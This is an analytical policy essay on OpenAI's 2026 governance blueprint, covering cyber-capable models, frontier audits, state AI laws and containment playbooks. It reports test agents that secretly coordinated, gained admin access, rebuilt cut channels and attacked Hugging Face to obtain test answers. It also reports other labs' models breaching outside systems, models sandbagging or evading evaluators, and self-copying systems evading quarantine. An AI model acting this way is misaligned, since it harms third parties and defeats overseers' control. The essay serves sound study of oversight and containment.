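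Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI suspected that the training data might have contained some answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered along the way. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a protected browser opened a file. These strong results make Altman's basic claim about finding weaknesses hard to dispute, but they do not show that attackers had the same ability.

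OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It released the model on 3 September but initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's training failed to stop about one in twelve of these requests, so OpenAI still needs its other layers of safeguards. In April the company had expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for upcoming models, but less than five months later it had added a good deal to them.

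### The Binance theft

The largest attack relevant to Altman's warning came in late October, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times what thieves took from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026) that the FBI blamed North Korea. If the FBI is right, a state committed the theft, although the motive looks like an ordinary criminal's.

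How much AI mattered in the Binance hack is disputed. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026) that the tool was Binance's own. He thought the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

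That seems a fair reading of the method, though the hackers may still have used AI for some of those steps. North Korean hackers were using fake job offers well before language models were much help. The hijacked tool still matters because companies increasingly give AI tools access to their systems, and an intruder who controls such a tool may be able to use that access. Finding bugs in conventional software would only partly address this. The sham interviews also show that patient attackers are good at pretending to be somebody else, which is a concern for any programme that gives out powerful models after an identity check.

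The theft easily counts as a significant cyber threat, so at least the weak form of Altman's one-year forecast had come true by December. But the theft is poor evidence for the mechanism he described, in which AI finds weaknesses in software and attackers use them. Whether the theft was "world-shaking" depends on what Allen meant. The loss was huge, but an attack that closed hospitals or cut off power in several countries would fit the phrase better.

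### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that they are not an immediate threat to the public. Because the discovery was made in a laboratory setting, it does not by itself show what criminals or states can do. But the companies also noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

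Official warnings had been harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is mainly to valuable secrets and still some way off, but the government did not explain this. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the week's conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

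The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. Anthropic was more open in July, when it published an attack that a researcher had developed with Mythos Preview against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. It had warned HAWK's designers in June and released a full paper. Secrecy is easier to defend for cryptography already in wide use, because publication could give attackers the method before anybody has replaced the system. But without these details, independent experts cannot judge how serious the problem is, and banks and hospitals cannot tell which of their systems to replace first.

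Altman's remedy requires a friendly laboratory to find weaknesses early, and in this case one did. A repair is also available, since the US standards agency NIST has already published post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. But everyone who communicates with a system has to be able to use the new method, so the change is much slower than an ordinary patch. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably need longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching will protect only new messages, because an attacker who has recorded old ones can keep them until they can be read.

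## Audits of the most capable models

Outsiders have to rely on the two companies' claims about the cryptographic weaknesses, and on developers' own accounts for much of what is reported about their models. To address this, the April blueprint proposes audits, in which an outside party examines a model or its developer against a stated standard. But it postpones compulsory audits to an unspecified future and omits most of the details that would determine how strict they are.

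### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI first wants to develop audit standards and "catalyze a network of auditors". It then wants to "prepare for a future" in which a narrow set of models that pose national security risks need audits both before and after release. The blueprint, as quoted by The Decoder, says these models could materially advance "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks".

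OpenAI does not explain how anyone would know that this future had arrived. By the company's own measures, it arguably had. OpenAI had treated at least one of its models as highly capable in biology since July 2025, and within five months of the blueprint it announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can break into well-protected systems without human help, which surely advances cyber risk materially.

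OpenAI's one-line summary of the idea also doesn't say who would write the standards. CAISI is the natural candidate, because OpenAI wants to strengthen it and already works with it under a voluntary agreement, described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Salvaggio reported that national security agencies would help, and for some risks their help would be necessary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In June OpenAI added that the federal government has classified intelligence and CBRN expertise that no company can replicate. Private auditors could probably do much of the work on cyber and biological risks, but not on nuclear weapons.

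### From the standard to the consequences

A standard has to define a danger specifically enough for an auditor to check. The definitions in OpenAI's governance framework could be a starting point. A model reaches the middle of the framework's three chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tiers if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the top tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. An auditor would still need a test procedure and a pass mark, since reasonable people can disagree about how much help is meaningful.

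The auditor then needs access to a version of the model without safeguards. Anyone with an account can check whether a hosted model refuses dangerous requests, but this doesn't show what the model could do for a user who got past the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, goes further and recommends that auditors see non-public information and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July began in a test environment, so an audit of released products alone could easily have missed the problem. The April proposal does not settle how much access an auditor would get.

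OpenAI names the risks that audits should cover but doesn't specify which tests auditors should use. The company's procedure starts with automated tests, which measure proxies for a dangerous ability. A weak result can help rule the ability out, but a strong one does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI therefore also consults experts and uses slower outside evaluations. An auditor could rerun the company's tests, which would catch dishonest or careless reporting. Designing new tests costs more but could also reveal dangers that the company never looked for.

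Another open question is who should see the audit results. Publishing them in full might give attackers a list of the dangerous tasks a model does well, while reporting them only to the company would give the public no assurance. A sensible compromise would be to send the full report to the government and publish a summary.

The most serious gap is that the blueprint doesn't say what happens when a model fails an audit. The developer might have to delay the release, add safeguards or limit who can use the model, or it might not have to do anything. OpenAI partly answered this in June. According to longform.social, it proposed that CAISI assess the most capable models before release but have no power to block them. A developer could then release a model after a bad assessment, though at considerable legal and political risk.

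In June, before audit rules were in place, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give agencies early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before wider release, as Fortune (2026) reported. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI started with a limited preview and described its cooperation as voluntary.

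The administration made the request while it was still building its framework for testing models, so OpenAI faced a consequence before the standard was finished. This gives companies a good reason to want formal audits, even strict ones. A published standard would let them predict the government's objections and let outsiders judge whether a restriction was justified.

### What the tests can miss

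OpenAI treats a one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A model that passes in March might be dangerous in September, with the same weights, if someone builds better tools around it. This is a strong argument for auditing models after release as well as before.

The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in a laboratory, so an auditor with 30 days of early access could not repeat it before release. Even with enough time, a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate effect, and larger trials cost more. Auditors will therefore mostly use faster tests, such as written questions, which provide less evidence of what a person could do in a laboratory.

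A capable model might also distort its own results. In the lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control, a model can recognise a test when prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and the definitions are not evidence that any current model cheats in audits. But if a model reached the middle tier, its good results on other tests would be much less reliable, so an auditor should test early for the ability to evade detection.

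Tests can overstate ability too if some of the answers end up in the training data, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench. Auditors could reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret from developers.

A cheaper option is to review the developer's evidence without running new experiments, as MCNAIR did for Anthropic's biology verdict on Mythos 5.1. Such a review can show that the evidence is weak but cannot provide stronger evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what different audits can conclude. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These levels would make it harder for a company to present a quick review as proof that its model is safe.

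### Checking whether a company keeps its own rules

An auditor can also examine the company's conduct instead of the model. If a developer promises to test every new model for biological risks before release, a compliance auditor checks that the tests took place and that the right people approved the release, while a capability auditor tests the model itself. The two auditors can reach opposite conclusions, because a company can follow weak rules perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

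The developer can also change the rules it is audited against. After Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026, a compliance auditor would have had to apply the new wording, even if it made the threshold easier to stay below. Only a standard set outside the company solves this problem. Compliance audits are still worth having, because staff might ignore a good safety policy when a competitor is about to launch.

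Three states have passed laws on frontier models, and only one requires audits. The laws share much of their wording, and their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

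California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a frontier model. The developer must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so. California's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, and the vetoed SB 1047 had included them, according to Salvaggio in Tech Policy Press.

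New York came closer to requiring audits. Its RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, included a yearly independent audit of safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no audit requirement. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks, much as in California. New York can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but without an audit, officials may never learn of the violation.

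Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Daily Herald reported that only five state senators voted against the bill and that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported transparency to verification.

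Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* do not begin until 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Once a year, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its risk management and disclosure duties, including following its own framework. The auditor also assesses internal controls and explains any serious deviations. The law does not require the auditor to test a model's capabilities or judge whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible.

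The Illinois law specifies several steps that OpenAI left open in April. Auditors must have relevant technical experience and get all the materials they reasonably need. The company may require them to work on its premises and take no notes, which protects secrets but makes it harder to recheck a finding later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor, so a firm that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. Illinois could remove that incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from the fees it already charges large developers to administer the law.

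The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe and justify the redactions. The state also gets a redacted copy, although the law provides for cases in which officials hold a full one. This is weaker than the compromise of giving the government the full report and everyone else a summary.

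The Illinois General Assembly made it a violation for a developer to skip the audit or break its own framework. A bad audit report does not by itself lead to a fine, and the audit provisions do not require a developer to withdraw a model. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, and Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity will probably matter more than the fine.

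The audits are also too infrequent to check each model before release. Anthropic issued three biology verdicts on new Mythos models between June and November 2026, and a yearly audit could easily have come after all of them. Illinois will learn something about a company's habits, while the audits OpenAI told policymakers to prepare for would examine particular models in time to affect their release, so the two would complement each other. The Illinois audit could also become a national rule, since OpenAI's June framework would write all three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

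### Which models to audit

According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants the requirements to apply "only to a small number of companies and the most advanced models" so that they don't restrict broad access to AI. This limit could exempt some of the models that worry Altman most.

Suppose a model can help a novice make a known pathogen once it scores 60 on some test. In January, a closed model scores 60 and gets an audit because it is one of the three most advanced models in the world. By July, the best closed models score 80, and another developer is about to publish the weights of a model that scores 60. A six-month lag is within the range that researchers have estimated for open-weight models in cyber skills.

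A rule that covers every model above 60 would include this open-weight model, but a rule that covers only the three most advanced models would not. The model has the same dangerous ability that the closed model had in January, and nobody can recall it once it is published, so the audit has to happen before publication. Since users can fine-tune the safeguards away, the auditor should test a version without them.

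OpenAI's wording could mean that audits apply only to models that both raise CBRN or cyber risks and are among the most advanced, which would exempt the open-weight model. But "the most advanced models" could also be just a prediction of which models will be dangerous enough at first, in which case the open-weight model would need an audit. OpenAI would do better to say plainly that audits depend on how dangerous a model is.

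The company already uses fixed thresholds in its own governance framework. Its middle CBRN tier compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the spread of other capable models does not make a new one look safer. The Illinois law similarly disregards information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the source is another foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This prevents a developer from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to another one.

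The states' thresholds for computing power and revenue are fixed too, but they don't measure danger. As training methods improve, a developer might reach a score of 60 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A laboratory that gives its weights away might also earn less than $500 million. In Illinois, it would have to publish a basic transparency report for a model above the computing threshold but would not need an audit. An advantage of these thresholds is that a company knows in advance whether the law covers it, whereas discovering a model's abilities requires testing. A regulator could combine the approaches by requiring a cheap screening test above a fairly low computing threshold and a full audit only for models that do worryingly well on the test.

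Narrow rules protect small developers. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Most AI businesses would never face this cost under the state laws. New York's law, for example, does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

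Crews thinks such arrangements help the largest companies anyway. He argues that compliance and reporting burden smaller innovators more, but this argument is weak while only the largest companies need audits. His complaint that federal standards favour a few large firms is more serious here. Large developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, so the standards may come to fit those developers' methods. Government buyers and insurers might then demand an audit from every supplier, including those the law exempts. A company close to the threshold would also have a reason to stay below it.

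A fixed capability threshold worsens the conflict with small developers because more companies will cross it as the technology spreads. OpenAI cannot promise both to cover every model with a dangerous ability and to keep the number of covered companies small. If it has to choose, it should give up the limit on companies, since a developer's size makes no difference to what a terrorist can do with a downloaded model. CAISI could test small developers' models at public expense, which would answer much of the complaint about cost. Public funding would not help with a foreign developer that has no business in the United States and publishes its weights without seeking approval.

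## Containing dangerous models and coordinating across borders

Audits can't stop a developer from publishing an unaudited model, and even a good auditor can miss a danger that users discover later. The April blueprint calls for "coordinated playbooks" for such cases (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to The Decoder, OpenAI has in mind situations where somebody has published a model's weights or a system has started to copy itself. The playbooks would resemble the incident response plans that cybersecurity teams and public health agencies use.

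The idea goes back at least to *Deployment corrections* (2023), which adapted incident response from cybersecurity and other industries to AI models found to be dangerous after release. Its remedies included restricting who could use a model, limiting what it could do, and withdrawing it. These all require the developer to control access, so the framework explicitly excluded open-source models. The April proposal mainly concerns the kind of model the framework excluded, so most of the earlier remedies would not work for it.

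### What can still be done

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in the morning, and by evening outside testers find that the model gives serious help with cyberattacks. Platforms that host AI models, such as Hugging Face, can take the file down. This would stop most casual users, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them and could pass them on. The first hours matter most, so the platform should know beforehand whose warning to trust.

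Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run the model. The largest models need expensive specialised chips, which few people own. But a provider would first have to recognise the model, which a customer may have altered, and monitor its customers' work more closely than many of them would like. Refusals would not stop groups with their own chips, or anyone whose model is small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

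*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that American law can reach both kinds of company. According to the commentary, a ban would push dangerous models into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, and the main gap would be providers outside US jurisdiction. This seems right about ordinary businesses, which have little reason to break the law for a cheaper model, but it is less reassuring about terrorists, who break the law anyway, and states with their own data centres.

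Protecting the targets doesn't depend on finding the copies. If the model is good at attacking a certain kind of software, developers can use it to find the flaws and patch them. Early access to closed models may give them a head start, though the slow patching after Project Glasswing suggests many developers would waste part of it. For a model that helps with biological weapons, the equivalent measures are DNA screening and defences against outbreaks.

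Public warnings help organisations decide what to fix first, but attackers can also use them to learn which model to download. A playbook could reduce this problem by having officials warn hospitals, utilities and software developers privately first, then everyone else once the main repairs are ready. The police can pursue people who use the model to commit crimes, though usually only after some harm has occurred.

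Each of these measures offers only partial protection, so much of the useful work has to happen before a model is released. Britain's AI Security Institute considers it especially important for open-weight models to filter dangerous material out of the training data and to give auditors full access before the developer decides whether to release.

A system that copies itself can do harm without any users. But it needs computers, so the companies that provide them become the most important defence. They can watch for activity that no customer can explain, isolate the affected machines and tell other providers what to look for. Police may have nobody to arrest, but they can seize machines. Software developers can fix the flaws that let the system spread.

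Finding every copy would be hard. If there are 200 copies and responders have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, they have only a 13% chance of finding them all. But containment may not require finding every copy, since doctors can end an epidemic without finding every infected person, as long as each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. If each copy made an average of 0.8 further copies before responders removed it, the first 200 would lead to about 800 more before the spread stopped. With an average of 1.2, the outbreak would keep growing.

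On this view, removing copies quickly matters more than removing all of them at once. But the calculation depends on the system continuing to behave in the same way. Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might be able to read the quarantine plan and stay inactive until the responders stopped looking.

Governments also need a plan for a model that is still on known servers but whose developer refuses to restrict it or no longer can. This is technically the easiest case, because a cloud provider can switch the machines off. The difficulty is legal, because someone needs the authority to order the shutdown.

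### Who could give the order

OpenAI leaves that question open. *Policy Analysis*, an anonymous critique of the blueprint, criticizes OpenAI for proposing no independent government authority to act without the companies' cooperation. Voluntary cooperation will often be enough, since few hosting companies want to distribute a dangerous model. But it is much less dependable when the evidence is disputed or when a provider would lose a large customer by cooperating.

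So far the US government has improvised. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*, an August 2026 newsletter, it has tried to restrict access to frontier models through a supply chain risk designation and export controls, neither of which Congress designed for an AI emergency. The newsletter also cites a WIRED report that the White House planned to extend its voluntary pre-release review to open-weight models once they reach the frontier. For models with published weights, such a review could achieve more than any playbook if developers took part.

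After the incidents described below, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers "maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a covered system. This would help with hosted models but not with copies on other people's computers. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to impose security duties on more companies, including services that run other developers' models. Those services would have to carry out many of the steps in a containment playbook, so the request usefully adds to the April text, but a duty to secure their systems would not necessarily require them to shut down a model on request.

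Whoever has the authority also needs to know when to use it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a finding by Guidelight AI Standards, which studies safety practices, that few leading laboratories have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. Others may have private plans, but cloud providers and governments cannot rehearse them without seeing them.

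The comparison with public health is most useful here, because health officials generally know before an epidemic which diseases doctors must report and who can order a quarantine. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee has adopted for AI the four-stage framework of prevention, warning, response and recovery that the country already uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks. The framework still lacks much of the technical detail. The paper suggests supplying some of it with thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, and measures that developers plan in advance, which would also address RAND's complaint.

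An American version could let a named official order a hosting company or cloud provider to suspend a model for, say, 72 hours, and require a court to approve any extension. This would allow a quick response while limiting the opportunity for political abuse, which Crews fears from most federal powers over AI. Three days would be enough time to warn the likely targets, though it might not be enough to settle a technical dispute.

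### Models that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, four companies' models entered real outside systems during tests. In the best-documented case, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its models escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The escape began long before anyone outside the company noticed. According to the Center for AI Safety's account of a talk by OpenAI researchers, AI agents in separate test environments had been leaving messages for each other since May. The messages seem to have started when researchers failed to give one model a file it needed, and the model tried to ask other models for it. The agents then helped each other complete their tests.

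OpenAI found out on 4 July, when changes made by the agents caused a service outage and revealed that they had gained administrative privileges. The company withdrew the privileges, repaired the system and continued training. It also removed the agents' means of communication, but they found another within days. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Their reasoning records suggest that some of them recognised this was not allowed. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that, days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers.

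The outage was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI responded roughly as a conventional security team would respond to an intruder, by removing the access, patching the flaw and resuming work. That was not enough, because the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for ways round obstacles. Patching a flaw stops malware that relies on it, but may only delay a system that can search for another. A rule that all similar runs must stop until someone can explain the agents' behaviour, and not just the flaw they used, would have delayed OpenAI somewhat in July but might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

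OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems.

After the attack, Anthropic checked its own records and found similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. SecureWorld traces a misconfiguration to a third-party safety evaluation.

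The configuration mistake only partly explains the incidents. A model that attacks what it takes to be a simulated target is doing its job, but Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Better configuration would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have changed how the models treat such evidence.

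Meta also found a case after the Hugging Face attack, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed break-ins by its model. The companies often discovered these events late. Hugging Face raised the alarm in OpenAI's case, and Anthropic and Meta found theirs retrospectively.

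### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described its first changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Straight after the incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. OpenAI also redesigned its research systems so that breaking into one of them would not be enough to reach the internet.

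Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. Simple detectors check every step of a model's output and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

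So up to an hour might pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. OpenAI announced further measures on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it now monitors all internal use of its models with tools, after learning that isolated environments alone could not contain them. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that work stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The automatic stop is more important than the 35-second halt because, when humans have to decide, most of the delay comes before anyone gives the instruction.

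The monitoring itself may be unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that the incident's records were so large and complicated that investigators had to use AI models to analyse them. Greenblatt found their analysis often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. Fortune concludes that using AI to monitor other models' reasoning may not be a very effective defence. This goes a little far, because a monitor can detect that an agent has reached a forbidden system without being able to summarise two months of messages. But staff with 30 minutes to decide will often have to rely on such summaries, and one that confidently and wrongly reassures them could be worse than no reassurance at all.

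All these incidents were much easier to contain than those playbooks are meant for. The developers wanted to stop the models, and could do so once they knew what was happening because the models were still on computers they controlled. Hugging Face knows a great deal about AI and detected the attack itself, which a small hospital might not have done. The agents were trying to get test answers, so they had no particular reason to keep running afterwards. A playbook would have to work when nobody knows where all the copies are, and perhaps when the people running them want to cause harm, and OpenAI's 35-second stop would not help in those cases.

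### Slowing down instead

The incidents lend weight to an objection that two critics made in April, before the incidents came to light. In *OpenAI #16*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz dismissed most of the blueprint as a public relations exercise but thought the playbooks at least started a conversation. He saw little sign that OpenAI understood how hard containment would be, and asked, "What makes you think that you can do that?" Researchers have not solved the problem since. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* still listed incident response and ways to control highly capable systems among its research priorities.

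Mowshowitz also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Soares welcomed OpenAI's admission that it might lose control of its systems but wanted a better response than "we'll try our best to contain it". He did not think that fellowships to study containment playbooks fulfilled the company's duties to the people it was putting at risk. He wanted OpenAI to say openly that the technology was horribly dangerous and that the company would prefer a much slower pace worldwide.

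Mowshowitz doubts that containment can work, whereas Soares thinks a company that believes its own warnings should do something else first. In July, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, made a concrete proposal of that kind. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The best reply is that most dangerous models will not be superintelligent. An open-weight model that helps criminals attack hospitals can do a lot of damage even if it is no better at strategy than the people trying to contain it. Taking down most copies and patching the most exposed systems could prevent much of that damage. Playbooks would still be needed during a slowdown, because existing models would remain available, some developers might cheat, and any agreement would need a plan for responding to cheating. Writing a playbook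 also costs far less than delaying a frontier model.

This reply has merit, but it does not address the case that worries Soares most. If a superintelligence were trying to evade a team of humans with AI help, it is hard to see why anyone would expect the team to win. Even the weaker agents of 2026 built a new means of communication within days of losing the old one. OpenAI chose to write about superintelligence, so critics can fairly judge the playbooks by how well they would work against it.

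Playbooks could also make release look safer than it is. A developer might publish a model more readily if it believes someone else has a plan for recalling it. Exercises would partly address this. If hosting companies and cloud providers practiced removing a harmless test model and still found copies in use a week later, everyone would see how hard it is to recall a published model.

OpenAI's position has changed. In late July, days after the company disclosed the attack, Altman told a podcast that the world was now "in the singularity" and that this would be "awesome for the world", as Zahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. By 2 August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) was describing Altman as trying to keep the advantages of open models while building an emergency brake for the frontier. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had slowed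 its own training. A slowdown at one company falls far short of the global one Soares wants, but it weakens any claim that frontier developers cannot slow down. An emergency brake also works only while the developer still controls the model, so Mowshowitz's doubt about what happens after release still applies.

### An international network

Even a country with a good playbook would soon face cases that cross borders. A Chinese company might publish a model on an American platform, and criminals might run it on servers in a third country to attack hospitals in Germany. To handle such cases, the April blueprint proposes a global network of AI institutes with agreed procedures for sharing information, evaluating models jointly and coordinating responses to crises. According to The Decoder, OpenAI thinks the network could eventually become an international framework comparable to existing multilateral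 bodies for security and standards.

Part of this already exists. In November 2024, government institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They have tested models together, partly to find out whether testers in different countries and languages get the same results. This work is valuable groundwork because governments are unlikely to act on each other's warnings if they cannot agree on what a test result means. But the members have concentrated on measurement, and in December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. OpenAI's proposal would mainly add crisis response.

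The existing network has no Chinese member, which is a serious weakness for containment because Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models. An American institute that discovers a dangerous ability in one of them would want to reach somebody in Beijing within hours. China's work on emergency response for AI suggests that such a contact would exist. Sharing the details is harder, because a finding that helps one government protect its hospitals may help another attack them. A sensible minimum would be to share the model's name and the fact that it is dangerous, but withhold the method.

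Crews opposes the idea and lists a "global network of AI Institutes" among the things Washington should avoid. He objects generally that technical bodies of this kind give governments influence over private companies without clear authority from legislators. That worry is reasonable if the network sets binding rules, but much weaker if it passes on warnings.

OpenAI returned to the subject in September with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for a way to make national and international standards compatible, common measurements, and shared protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead this work. Its *Collective cyberdefense* also urged governments to coordinate incident response and recovery worldwide. Neither the April idea nor the later proposals would by themselves let officials in one country order a company in another to remove a model.

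Two initiatives in November 2026 overlapped with OpenAI's April proposals. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The shared alerts are close to what OpenAI proposed, and it helps that companies signed too, since they will often be the first to know of an incident. But the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier models, did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta, two of the four companies whose models broke out of their tests that summer.

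Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The UN could bring in China and the many countries without their own AI institutes. But UN negotiations are slow, and open-weight equivalents of today's restricted models may well appear before the framework exists.

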